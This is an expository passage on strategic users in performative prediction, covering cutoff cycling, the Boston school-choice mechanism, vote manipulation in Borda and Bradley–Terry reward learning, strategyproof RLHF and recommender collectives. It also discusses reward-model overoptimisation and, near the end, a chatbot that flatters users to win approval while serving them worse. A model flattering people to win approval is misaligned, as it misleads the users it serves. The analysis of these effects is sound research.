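The convergence theorem doesn't apply when the system makes yes-or-no decisions and the operator wants to make as few wrong ones as possible, because the number of wrong decisions is not a convex loss. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies this case with a rule that accepts everyone whose score $x$ is at least $\theta$. The chance that a person is qualified rises with $x$ and passes 50% at some point.

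Strategic users in this model know the cutoff $\theta$ and raise their score to exactly $\theta$ if they gain more from acceptance than they lose by raising it. Non-strategic users never change their score. Whether a user is strategic is unrelated to their score or qualifications. A cutoff is locally stable if no small change to it would reduce errors on the data it produces.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that locally stable cutoffs exist when everyone is strategic and when nobody is, but not for any mixture in between.

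As an invented example, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a user's chance of being qualified equals their unmanipulated score, so the best cutoff for unmanipulated scores is 0.5. Half the users are strategic and can raise their scores by up to 0.4. The operator starts with a cutoff of 0.8.

All strategic users with scores between 0.4 and 0.8 move up to 0.8, which leaves only non-strategic users in that range. Most of those above 0.5 are qualified, so the operator could lower the cutoff to 0.5 and reduce the error rate on the current data from 30% to 25.5%. The strategic users at 0.8 are accepted at either cutoff.

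Once the operator deploys the new cutoff, strategic users with scores as low as 0.1 move up to 0.5. Only 30% of the people who gather there are qualified, and the error rate rises to 33%. The best response to these data is a cutoff just above 0.5, which rejects everyone gathered there and hardly affects anyone else. The strategic users then move up to the new cutoff, and the operator raises it again.

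If the operator can set the cutoff in steps of 0.01, the cutoff takes 17 rounds to climb from 0.5 to 0.67, and it never returns to 0.8. At 0.67, 47% of the users crowded at the cutoff are qualified, so excluding them gains little, while the rule is rejecting many qualified non-strategic users between 0.5 and 0.67. The operator then lowers the cutoff to 0.5, and the climb starts over.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. At a low cutoff, the crowd is mostly unqualified, so the operator gains by raising the cutoff just above it. At a high cutoff, the only people just below are non-strategic and mostly qualified, so the operator gains by lowering the cutoff. If everyone were strategic, nobody would be just below the cutoff, and lowering it slightly would make no difference on the observed data. Any cutoff of 0.7 or more would then be stable in the example, because at least half of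 the crowd would be qualified.

The size of the cycle depends on the mixture:

| Strategic share | Lowest cutoff in the cycle | Highest cutoff in the cycle | Best cutoff if the operator never changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The theorem rules out a stable cutoff whether nearly all users are strategic or nearly all are non-strategic, but in practice the cutoff moves more in the first case. Adding a few non-strategic users to a strategic population makes a previously stable cutoff swing between 0.5 and 0.7, while the cutoff for a non-strategic population fluctuates only slightly when a few strategic users join.

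Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a simulation of 100,000 people. Half were qualified, with scores centred on 1, and half unqualified, with scores centred on 0. Retraining converged when everyone was strategic but swung widely when only 1% were non-strategic.

In the example with equal shares, the operator would do better to stop retraining and keep the cutoff at 0.7, which gives an error rate of 29% every time. But from the data collected at 0.7, the operator would expect a cutoff of 0.5 to lower the error rate to 27%, when switching to it would raise the rate to 33%.

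Other mixtures behave less abruptly. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a population in which only people with negative labels, such as spammers, are strategic. It bounds how much worse a learner does over time than the best fixed rule, and the bound moves between the known results for all-strategic and all-non-strategic populations as the share of strategic users changes. That learner accounts for strategic responses when it updates its rule, whereas plain retraining fits each new dataset as though the data would stay the same.

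### People who miss the cutoff

Jagadeesan and colleagues doubt that real people respond as precisely as their theorem assumes. If they did, people would cluster exactly at each cutoff, with nobody just below it. Many lenders used a FICO credit score of 620 as a cutoff for their best loan rates, but the distribution of scores in a 2003 dataset has no visible jump there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews, yet ratings don't bunch at the rounding points.

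Scores on New York's high-school exit exams bunched at the pass marks because teachers adjusted them while grading. The bunching disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures. In a field experiment in Kenya, researchers rewarded participants if an app guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the app's exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction the formula rewarded, but by widely varying amounts.

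The paper therefore proposes a "noisy response" model, in which each strategic user responds to the true cutoff plus a random error. Some users aim too low and fail, some aim higher than they need to, and some don't try because they think the cutoff is out of reach. Users who would have clustered at the cutoff are spread out, so the data change smoothly as the cutoff moves.

That smoothness guarantees that a locally stable cutoff exists. Suppose an operator takes a small step in whichever direction reduces errors on the current data. If the data change smoothly with the cutoff, the result of the step depends continuously on the starting cutoff. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then implies that the step leaves some cutoff unchanged, and at that cutoff no small change reduces errors on the current data. The argument still holds when non-strategic users are added, because the sum of two smooth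 functions is smooth, so a locally stable cutoff exists for every mixture. In the paper's simulation, the large swings also shrink.

Retraining can fail to reach a stable cutoff even when one exists. If the random errors in the half-strategic example have a standard deviation of 0.32, which is large compared with the 0.4 that people can move, retraining from 0.8 moves the cutoff to about 0.54, and it settles near 0.55. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a locally stable cutoff still exists at about 0.68, but a full refit there would move the cutoff to 0.5 and the cycle would continue. An operator who made only small changes to the cutoff could stay at 0.68.

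### The cost of assuming that everyone is strategic

An operator could avoid the cycle by predicting how people will respond and choosing the performatively optimal cutoff directly. The operator would have to guess how strategic people are, and guessing too high harms the people the system judges. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure this harm by the social burden, the average amount a qualified person would have to spend to get accepted.

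Under mild assumptions, among all response models that meet two requirements, the one in which everyone responds perfectly leads to the highest optimal cutoff, and so to the greatest social burden. The requirements are that nobody spends more than acceptance is worth, and that lowering the cutoff never causes anyone to lose a place. Non-strategic users and noisy responders both meet these requirements, so a population that includes them never has a higher optimal cutoff than one in which everyone responds perfectly.

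In the running example, the best cutoff is 0.9 if everyone is strategic and 0.7 if half are. If half are but the operator assumes everyone is, the social burden rises from 29% to 61% of the value of acceptance, and the error rate rises from 29% to 33%. The error rate rises because the higher cutoff rejects every non-strategic user between 0.7 and 0.9, most of whom are qualified.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this mistake "over-defense". They argue that it can happen even when people are trying to be strategic, because those who dread the cost of changing or feel too far from the cutoff give up when a rational person would not. They also describe the opposite mistake, "under-defense", in which the operator underestimates how much people will change.

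### From cutoffs to reward models

The theorem on mixed populations concerns classification, where the operator learns a single cutoff and strategic users change their features while their true labels stay fixed. Nobody has proved an equivalent result for likes or comparisons, where users change the labels themselves. The question of how sharply the data respond to the model still applies to reward learning, where the conditions for convergence look hard to meet.

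*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes reward learning as a case of performative prediction. In iterated RLHF, an operator trains a language model against the current reward model, collects new comparisons of the language model's answers, and fits the next reward model to them, so each reward model determines which answers people compare next. A reward model would be performatively stable if training the language model against it and refitting to the new comparisons produced the same reward model.

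Wolf and colleagues point out that the low-sensitivity condition generally fails here, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the optimized language model. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the best policy gives A with probability $\sigma\big((r_A-r_B)/\beta\big)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward advantage of 0.001 for A hardly matters. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the value Wolf and colleagues used in their experiments, the same advantage would make the exactly optimal policy give A more than 99.99% of the time. A lightly penalized policy therefore behaves much like a cutoff on the difference in reward.

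They ran four rounds of this process with small open models, using a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters to supply all the labels. The gap between the learned reward and the gold reward narrowed from round to round, with little gain after the third. Some overoptimization (a high learned reward that the gold reward doesn't match) remained whatever they tried. Fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the language model from its original version each time. When they continued from the previous round's language model, it often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization.

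Since the gold model evaluates a given answer the same way in every round, it corresponds to a population of non-strategic raters with fixed tastes. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about mixed populations, but they show that the data can depend strongly on the reward model even when no users are strategic.

Strategic raters could add another cycle. In the earlier vote between two answers, honest feedback led to a policy that gives A 88% of the time. Suppose 20 of the 73 people who prefer A vote for B whenever the system gives A more than 70% of the time. After the first round they switch, so A gets only 53 votes and the new policy gives A 56% of the time. Since this is below 70%, they vote honestly in the next round, and the policy returns to giving A 88% of the time. An operator who refits the policy to the latest votes will repeat these two rounds forever.

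As with the cutoff, spreading out the responses dampens the cycle. Suppose the 20 strategic raters' limits are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The share of A then goes from 88% to 65%, 80%, 71% and 77%, and settles near 75%. But if the operator lowers $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the policy responds so strongly to the votes that the share ends up swinging between about 80% and 99%. This example uses invented numbers for a single pair of answers, so it shows that the cycle is possible in preference data, not that it occurs in any deployed system.

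### Keeping old data and mixing models

Retraining only on the newest data contributes to the cycling. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) gives an example in which five users choose between two services. If each service retrains only on its current users, the two classifiers can oscillate forever. If the services also use some earlier data, their classifiers converge to a state with no errors, provided such a state is possible.

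In the voting example where all 20 raters switch at 70%, an operator who fits the reward to every vote so far gets an average count of about 60 for A, and the policy's share of A then converges to 70%. The same approach stops the forecast in the earlier example from jumping between 0 and 1. Starting from a forecast of 0, refitting to the whole history gives 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, which converge to ½.

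Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, turn this into a general result by letting the operator deploy a mixture of models. For each prediction, the operator picks one model from the mixture at random, and people respond to the model they get. The mixture $\mu$ is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data:

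$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta))\big]\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta',\mathcal{D}(\theta))\big].$$

The operator can find such a mixture with any learning algorithm that has low regret, where regret is the total loss over all rounds minus the loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing uniformly at random among the models from $T$ rounds is stable up to an error of regret divided by $T$, in expectation over the data. Retraining on the full history has low regret if the loss is strongly convex. The result holds however people respond, including when the population is mixed or behaviour changes suddenly.

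Deploying a mixture of models instead of a single one avoids a computational barrier. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once $\rho$ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable single model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. A later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number of models an operator must deploy to find a stable mixture. That number grows with the number of parameters and only logarithmically with the desired precision. When $\rho$ is at most 1, the operator can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model.

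These guarantees need a convex loss. The later paper includes a non-convex example in which no mixture comes close to being stable. The error rate in the cutoff problem isn't convex, so the results don't settle what mixing would do there. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the scores, which covers a small table of answers, but it isn't convex in the parameters of a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the first algorithm with a proof of convergence to a stable policy also relied on a low-sensitivity assumption, according to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

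Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when a model's influence is strong, as long as people respond in proportion to its predictions. In his example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality $s$ and partly on the platform's own prediction $f$, because the platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch. If the strength of that influence is $b$ and the operator penalizes large predictions with weight $\kappa$, each round of retraining gives

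$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b\,f_t}{1+\kappa}.$$

This converges whenever $|b| < 1+\kappa$, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any amount of influence. If a video's viewers differ in how much promotion affects them, only the average effect matters, so a mixed audience causes no special difficulty.

Differences between audiences affect where the predictions settle. Suppose two videos both have quality 1, but promotion strongly affects the viewers of one ($b=0.5$) and has no effect on the viewers of the other ($b=0$). Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 and 1. Setting $\kappa=1$ narrows the gap, and they settle at 0.67 and 0.5. Both predictions are stable in each case, but the platform ranks one video higher only because its viewers are easier to influence.

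The voting example has a similar problem. When retraining includes all the old votes, the reward gap between A and B settles at about 0.42, whereas honest votes would put it at 1. Retraining no longer cycles, but the learned reward still understates how much people prefer A.

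## What strategic users cost or give to other users

In the voting example, 53 people vote honestly for A and get less of it because 20 others who also like A sometimes vote against it. Apart from anything the optimizer does to either group, strategic users can harm people who never think about the system, as they do here, but they can also help them. Economists first worked out who gains and who loses by studying school admissions, where strategic and non-strategic families compete for the same seats.

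### Families who game school choice

Between 1999 and 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 students to public schools with a procedure that economists call the Boston mechanism. Each family ranks the schools. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and fills its seats in order of priority, which depends on factors such as how near a student lives and whether a sibling already attends. In the second round, schools with seats left consider the students who ranked them second, and so on. Every admission is final, so a student who misses their first choice may find their second choice already full.

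Pathak and Sönmez (2008) analyse this mechanism in *Leveling the Playing Field*, where non-strategic families rank schools in their true order and strategic families play a best response. In one of their examples, three schools, here called Ash, Birch and Cedar, have one seat each. Ash gives Ines priority over Kim, and Birch gives priority to Kim, then Jack, then Ines.

| | True ranking | Boston, all honest | Boston, only Kim non-strategic | Deferred acceptance |
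|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Cedar | Ash | Ash |
| Jack | Birch, Cedar, Ash | Birch | Birch | Cedar |
| Kim | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash | Cedar | Birch |

If all three rank honestly, Ines loses Birch to Jack and ends up at Cedar. Ines does better by ranking Ash first, because Ines has higher priority there than Kim. Kim then turns to Birch and has the highest priority there, but Jack already has the seat. If Kim had also been strategic, Kim would have ranked Birch first and got in. Jack gains from Kim's mistake without misreporting, since Birch is Jack's favourite.

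The last column shows deferred acceptance, which Boston adopted in 2005. Schools hold applications provisionally and drop a student if someone with higher priority applies later, so nobody loses priority at a school by ranking it second. This makes the method strategyproof, meaning no student gains by misreporting.

Pathak and Sönmez prove that the same thing happens in general. The equilibria of the Boston mechanism are exactly the stable matchings of a modified problem in which non-strategic students have lower priority than all strategic students at every school except their first choice. (A matching is stable if no student prefers to their own school one that has a spare seat or has admitted someone with lower priority.) In the equilibrium that is best for them, strategic students do at least as well as under deferred acceptance. Some non-strategic students also do better, because they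 gain priority over other non-strategic students who ranked the same school lower.

Strategic families also have a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves. If a non-strategic student becomes strategic, that student does as well as before or better, while every student who was already strategic does as well as before or worse. In Boston, a group of about 180 parents met regularly to discuss tactics, such as ranking a less popular school first. Its leader opposed the change to deferred acceptance and asked the city to give parents more information instead. Pathak and Sönmez suggest that the group may have wanted to keep its advantage.

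*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found in the city's records both families who ranked schools strategically and families who did not. Nearly 20% of students ranked two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, which the parents' group advised against, and 27% of those students got into none of the schools on their list.

These theorems assume that each school ranks all students in a strict order. Many districts instead sort students into a few broad priority groups and break ties by lottery. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that non-strategic students can then do better than strategic ones. Suppose three students compete for two single-seat schools, and each values the better school at 3 and the other at 2. If all three are strategic, then in the symmetric equilibrium each ranks the better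 school first 80% of the time and expects a payoff of 5/3. Now suppose one student always ranks honestly. This helps that student only because the other two know about it and respond by ranking the better school first just 60% of the time. The honest student then expects 9/5, and the strategic students expect 8/5 each.

Strategic students may also stop competing for a school that non-strategic students want. In another of their examples, four students want the same single-seat school, which is worth 4 to each. Two are non-strategic and would accept nothing else. The other two are strategic and would settle for a second school worth 3. Under the Boston mechanism, the strategic students rank the second school first to avoid competing with the non-strategic students. This doubles the non-strategic students' expected payoff from 1 under deferred acceptance to 2, while the strategic students'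 expected payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that neither pattern is rare in large random markets where students find two schools acceptable and don't value the second much less than the first. Whatever the mix of strategic and non-strategic students, a fixed fraction of students would do better by being strategic, and another fixed fraction would do better by being non-strategic. Among both strategic and non-strategic students, a fixed fraction prefer the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance and a fixed fraction prefer the reverse.

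Studies of real districts disagree in the same way. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, do slightly better under the manipulable mechanism than under deferred acceptance. They estimate the gain at the equivalent of 0.07 miles of travel, and find it smaller for non-strategic students. Babaioff and colleagues also cite a study from Beijing in which non-strategic students did better than strategic ones, and one from Amsterdam in which students did worse than they would have under deferred acceptance.

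### Pooled comparisons as an election

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons gives everyone the same scores, unlike a school system, which gives each student a different seat. Users therefore compete over what those scores favour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes reward learning work much like an election. If the operator has plenty of comparisons and can give each answer any score, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is an answer's average share of the vote against a randomly chosen alternative. It does so because the best fit makes each answer's predicted average share equal its observed share.

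People can manipulate Borda elections by ranking a strong rival last. As an invented example, suppose 100 people compare answers A, B and C. Of these, 48 rank them A, B, C; another 44 rank them B, A, C; and the remaining 8 rank them C, A, B. The Borda scores, in percent, are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 74 | 68 | 8 |
| B's supporters put A last | 52 | 68 | 30 |
| A's supporters also put B last | 52 | 44 | 54 |

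B's supporters can make B win by pretending that A is worse than C, even though A beats B by 56 votes to 44 in a direct comparison. The non-strategic majority then loses its favourite answer because of a strategic minority. If A's supporters also pretend that B is worse than C, C wins, although 92 of the 100 people think it is the worst answer.

Some operators replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before they fit the reward. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. Using majority labels doesn't prevent the manipulation. When B's supporters put A last, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each answer wins one contest and all three tie.

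### One strategic labeler

A single labeler can do far more damage if the operator estimates how strongly each person feels. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study $k$ labelers with linear rewards. An answer $a$ has a list of features $x_a$, such as how detailed or warm it is, and labeler $i$ values it at

$$r_i(a) = w_i \cdot x_a,$$

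where $w_i$ holds the weight that labeler puts on each feature. The operator fits the weights from each labeler's comparisons and looks for the policy with the highest average reward. Labelers care about the final policy, so they may answer the comparisons as though they had different weights.

In their two-labeler example, answers have two features, say detail and warmth. One answer has 0.5 units of each, and the other has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The first labeler gives detail a weight of 1 and ignores warmth, while the second does the reverse. If both report honestly, their rewards add up to 1 for the balanced answer and 0.75 for the detailed one, so the balanced answer wins. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, the reported totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the detailed answer wins. The first labeler's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while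 the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

The worst case involves a feature that no labeler values. Suppose nine of ten labelers value only accuracy and the tenth values only a stylistic feature that hardly any answer has, each with a weight of 1. One answer has 0.99 units of accuracy. The other has no accuracy, 0.01 units of the stylistic feature and one unit of bullet points, the feature nobody values. If the tenth labeler claims to value bullet points with a weight of 9, the reported totals are 8.91 for the accurate answer and 9 for the bullet-pointed one, so the system gives the bullet-pointed one. The labelers' true total reward falls from 8.91 to 0.01, and the tenth labeler gains 0.01.

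Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that one strategic labeler can reduce welfare from nearly its maximum to nearly zero under a method that adds up the labelers' separate rewards. This is one of the few results on reward learning that explicitly covers a mixed population. They also show that labelers can manipulate a method designed to protect the worst-off labeler.

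The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency. A labeler with a weight of 1 chooses an answer with one more unit of the feature 73% of the time, and a labeler with a weight of 9 chooses it 99.99% of the time. Someone can therefore exaggerate a preference for bullet points by picking them every time, without having to state a weight of 9. Pooling the votes limits this exaggeration, since each vote counts once however consistent the voter is.

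### The price of a method that nobody can game

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof method must, in the worst case, lose at least a share

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the welfare that the best policy would achieve. With ten labelers, that is 90%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

The proof turns an election into a reward-learning problem. Each candidate becomes an answer, and each labeler values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof way of choosing answers would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any such rule either always elects the same voter's favourite or only ever elects one of two fixed candidates. Suppose there are ten labelers and one labeler's favourite always wins. If that labeler narrowly prefers answer A to answer B, while the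 other nine value B highly and A at almost nothing, the method picks A, with a total value of about 1, when B would have been worth nearly 10. A method limited to two answers does no better when every labeler values both at almost nothing. A method that randomizes between such rules is subject to the same bound.

The bound allows for any preferences and any set of possible answers. To get around it, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can set the average level of each feature independently, for example by being as detailed as possible with any amount of warmth. Their algorithm, the "pessimistic median", then has four steps:

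1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Work out the range of weights that each labeler's comparisons could plausibly support.
3. Take the median across labelers for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

In the bullet-point example, nine labelers put no weight on bullet points and one claims a weight of 9. The average is 0.9, but the median is 0, so the lie has no effect on the median. When the system can set features independently, the best policy maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. The policy therefore depends only on the sign of each median, which a labeler can't flip in their own favour by lying.

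The argument fails when features trade off against each other, as detail and warmth did earlier. Suppose three labelers weight detail and warmth at (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (1.5, 0.7). The medians are 1 and 0.6, so the balanced answer scores 0.8 and beats the detailed one, which scores 0.75. The first labeler slightly prefers the detailed answer and can make it win by claiming a weight of 1.5 on detail, which raises the median for detail to 1.5.

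Even under the independence assumption, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because the operator has to estimate the weights. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, the most that labeler $i$ can gain by lying is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{d/n}.$$

The factor $\kappa_i$ is small if that labeler's comparisons are informative about every policy the system might adopt. Comparisons that cover only the best policy aren't enough, since a lie could push the system towards any of the others. The bound on lost welfare has one term proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ and another proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. To double the number of labelers without increasing the second term, the operator needs four times as many comparisons from each. That may be feasible with paid labelers, but not with chatbot users who leave a heart on one message in a thousand.

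The first term is supposed to vanish as the number of labelers grows, because the proof relies on the median approaching the average. That is safe if tastes are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. If one labeler in ten values a feature at 10 and the rest value it at −1, the average weight is 0.1 and the median is −1, however many labelers there are. Using the median stops one person from exaggerating, but it also discards the sincere, strong preferences of a minority.

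### When lying backfires

Ordinary RLHF can also discourage lying if the operator doesn't optimize too hard. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies linear rewards and pooled comparisons. It proves a result for a deployed model that faces the same choices as the labelers did and picks each option with the probability that the fitted reward predicts. On average, the model affects each person's welfare exactly as if it picked a random labeler for each choice and copied their answer.

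As labelers come closer to always choosing the option they prefer, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule called voting by issues. Under this rule, the votes on each choice decide only that choice, so voting against your own preference can only hurt you on that choice and can't help you on any other.

This result differs from the Borda example, where decisive voters gained by lying, because the system uses the scores differently. If it draws random pairs of answers and picks from each pair with the fitted probabilities, each answer appears in proportion to its Borda score. With honest votes, people see A 49% of the time, B 45% and C 5%. When B's supporters put A last, these shares become 35%, 45% and 20%. They see B no more often than before, and they see C, their least favourite, in place of A some of the time. They gain from lying only if the optimizer favours the top-scoring answer strongly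 enough. For two answers that the starting model gives equally often, a penalty weight of $\beta=1$ reproduces the fitted probabilities, and a smaller $\beta$ shifts them further towards the higher-scoring answer. Optimizing harder can therefore give users a reason to misreport that they didn't have before.

Strategic labelers can also gain influence by hiding their doubts. Suppose 50 people mildly prefer A and 50 mildly prefer B, and each honestly picks their favourite 73% of the time. The votes split evenly. If A's supporters start choosing A every time, A gets 63.5% of the votes, although the two sides are equally large and feel equally strongly. B's supporters lose influence because their votes still reflect their doubts.

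Copying random labelers also has a drawback, which is that it ignores how much each choice matters to people. If a small group cares intensely about something that a large majority weakly opposes, the majority usually gets its way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large, but they found only limited losses in four real datasets. In one of these, which contains the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot answers, both RLHF and the strategyproof rule left some people worse off than a random choice would have.

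### People who can't afford to respond

Some people don't respond strategically because it would be too difficult or expensive for them. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) prove that when an institution makes its rule stricter to guard against gaming, any gain to the institution comes with a greater social burden on the people it judges. They also show that this burden can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups.

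*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) considers a setting where a disadvantaged group finds it harder to change its features than an advantaged one. According to Podimata's summary, the institution's best rule makes only false rejections in the disadvantaged group and only false acceptances in the advantaged group.

The earlier cutoff example shows a similar pattern if non-strategic people are the disadvantaged group. When half the population is strategic, the best fixed cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A strategic person with a score of 0.3 can still reach it, but non-strategic people with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 no longer pass.

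*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* proves that subsidizing manipulation for the disadvantaged group can leave members of both groups worse off and nobody better off. The institution responds to the subsidy by raising its cutoff, and reaching the higher cutoff can cost people more than the subsidy saves them. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) instead studies subsidies that lower the cost of improving real qualifications and leave the cost of manipulation unchanged. For a given amount of information about the rule, these subsidies reduce both the total cost to people and the gap between groups.

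Groups can differ in knowledge as well as money. Podimata's survey describes a model in which people learn about a rule from the experiences of others in their own group, as Boston's parents did. Even if the institution chooses its rule to maximize total welfare, some groups can end up worse off than before because they know less about the rule or find it harder to act on what they know.

### Why honest signals lose their value

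Strategic users can hurt honest ones even when nobody is competing for a seat or a vote, because they make everyone's feedback harder to interpret. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in how easily they can exaggerate. An observer sees only the combined result. As the incentive to exaggerate grows, people's actions reveal more about their ability to game the system and less about their natural actions.

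When some listeners exaggerate more than others, a music service can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone. Suppose the number of songs a person likes is the sum of real enthusiasm and exaggeration, and that the two are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. If someone likes ten more songs than average, the service's best guess is that five of those reflect enthusiasm. If stronger incentives double everyone's exaggeration, its variance quadruples, and the best guess drops to two. The service applies the same discount to a non-strategic fan who honestly liked all ten.

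Frankel and Kartik point out that when more observers can see people's actions, those actions can become less informative to the original observers. For example, if a music service showed users' likes to their friends, some users would start liking songs to impress them. The recommender would then learn less from likes, including about users who never changed their behaviour.

### When a strategic majority helps a minority

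Strategic users can also supply information that a system would otherwise miss. Fedorova and colleagues study recommenders that use one person's ratings to predict another's. These systems look for broad patterns in a table of users and items. When data is limited, they keep only the strongest patterns and may drop those of a small group with unusual tastes. The group's members then get recommendations for popular items they don't want.

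In an invented example, 100 majority users each rate the same four popular items at 1, and nine minority users each rate the same niche item at 1. Every other rating is 0. Each group's pattern of ratings has a singular value, a standard measure of how much of the ratings table the pattern accounts for. It is 20 for the majority and 3 for the minority. If the system ignores patterns with singular values below 5, it learns nothing about the minority.

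Now suppose half of the majority users give the niche item a positive rating of 0.9 that they don't mean. The strength of the second pattern rises to about 5.3, so the system keeps both patterns and recommends the niche item to the minority. The majority users still get popular items because they rated those higher.

In the example, the exaggerated rating helps the minority only if it is between about 0.83 and 1. Below that range, the second pattern stays too weak, and above it, the system infers that the participants themselves prefer the niche item. Fedorova and colleagues prove that exaggerating within similar limits is enough for an improvement in their more general model, provided the minority's tastes differ enough from the majority's. In the example, the strategy would also fail if all 100 majority users rated the niche item at 0.9, because the system would treat it as one more item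 that the majority likes and keep recommending popular items to the minority.

They also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books published in 2015, then trained three more versions on data in which 80% of the readers with mainstream tastes had added niche books to their shelves. The original version mostly recommended popular books to readers with niche tastes. Adding niche books collectively could significantly improve those readers' recommendations while barely affecting overall accuracy. The researchers simulated these additions, so the test doesn't show whether real readers could organize on that scale.

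The Goodreads collective and the labeler who pushed bullet points both claimed a taste they didn't have. A recommender can give each reader a different book, so the minority gained without taking anything from the majority. But the labelers all had to share one policy, so moving it towards one of them moved it away from the other nine. Sharing an output does less harm when people mostly agree about it, because they then have little to gain by lying.

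When something is scarce, strategic users hurt non-strategic users when they compete for the options those users want, as Ines did at Ash, and help them when they settle for something else. The effect also depends on whether the rule penalizes honesty, as the Boston mechanism does when it ignores a student's priority at their second choice.

Strategic users who mean well can also harm others. In the film example, a viewer who skips comedies makes the recommender's job easier and hurts nobody, but the same behaviour would mislead a system that used those clicks to recommend films to others. Members of a collective have a harder task, because they need to know roughly how much data the system has and how many others will take part. Fedorova and colleagues propose an algorithm that calculates how strongly participants should rate the item, but it requires them to pool information about their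 tastes. A group that wanted an item recommended less could coordinate in much the same way.

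## Which users an optimizer influences most

Strategic users affect other people through the system, but the system also affects each user directly. It can change what people enjoy or believe, and it can get more approval from them while serving them worse. Whether this mostly affects non-strategic users depends partly on what counts as influence.

### Two measures of influence

The survey of performative prediction by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describes performative power, a measure of how far a firm can move its users. Let $z(u)$ be data about user $u$ under the current system, and $z_f(u)$ the data if the firm made a change $f$. The firm's performative power is

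$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u), z_f(u)\big)\big],$$

the average distance the data of all users $\mathcal{U}$ move under whichever change moves them most.

The definition lets the investigator choose the data and the distance. If $z$ records how a user responds to a fixed set of outputs, the distance measures the shift in that user's feedback. If $z$ records what the user wants, or how well the system serves them, the distance measures the effect on the user, which is the $I(u)$ in the claim about non-strategic users. The two measures can rank the same people in opposite orders:

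| | Change in response to the same outputs | Change in what the user wants | Effect on how well the system serves the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic viewer who switches from clicking only on horror to clicking only on comedies | 80 of 200 films | None | No worse |
| Non-strategic listener who comes to like a heavily promoted genre | 30 of 100 songs | From 30% to 60% of the genre | Depends on whether the old or new tastes count |
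| Chatbot user who always approves of flattery, once the chatbot starts flattering | None | None | Worse |

Strategic users have the largest feedback shift, almost by definition. The chatbot user in the last row gives the same feedback on any given answer under every system, so a measure based on feedback would show no influence on them.

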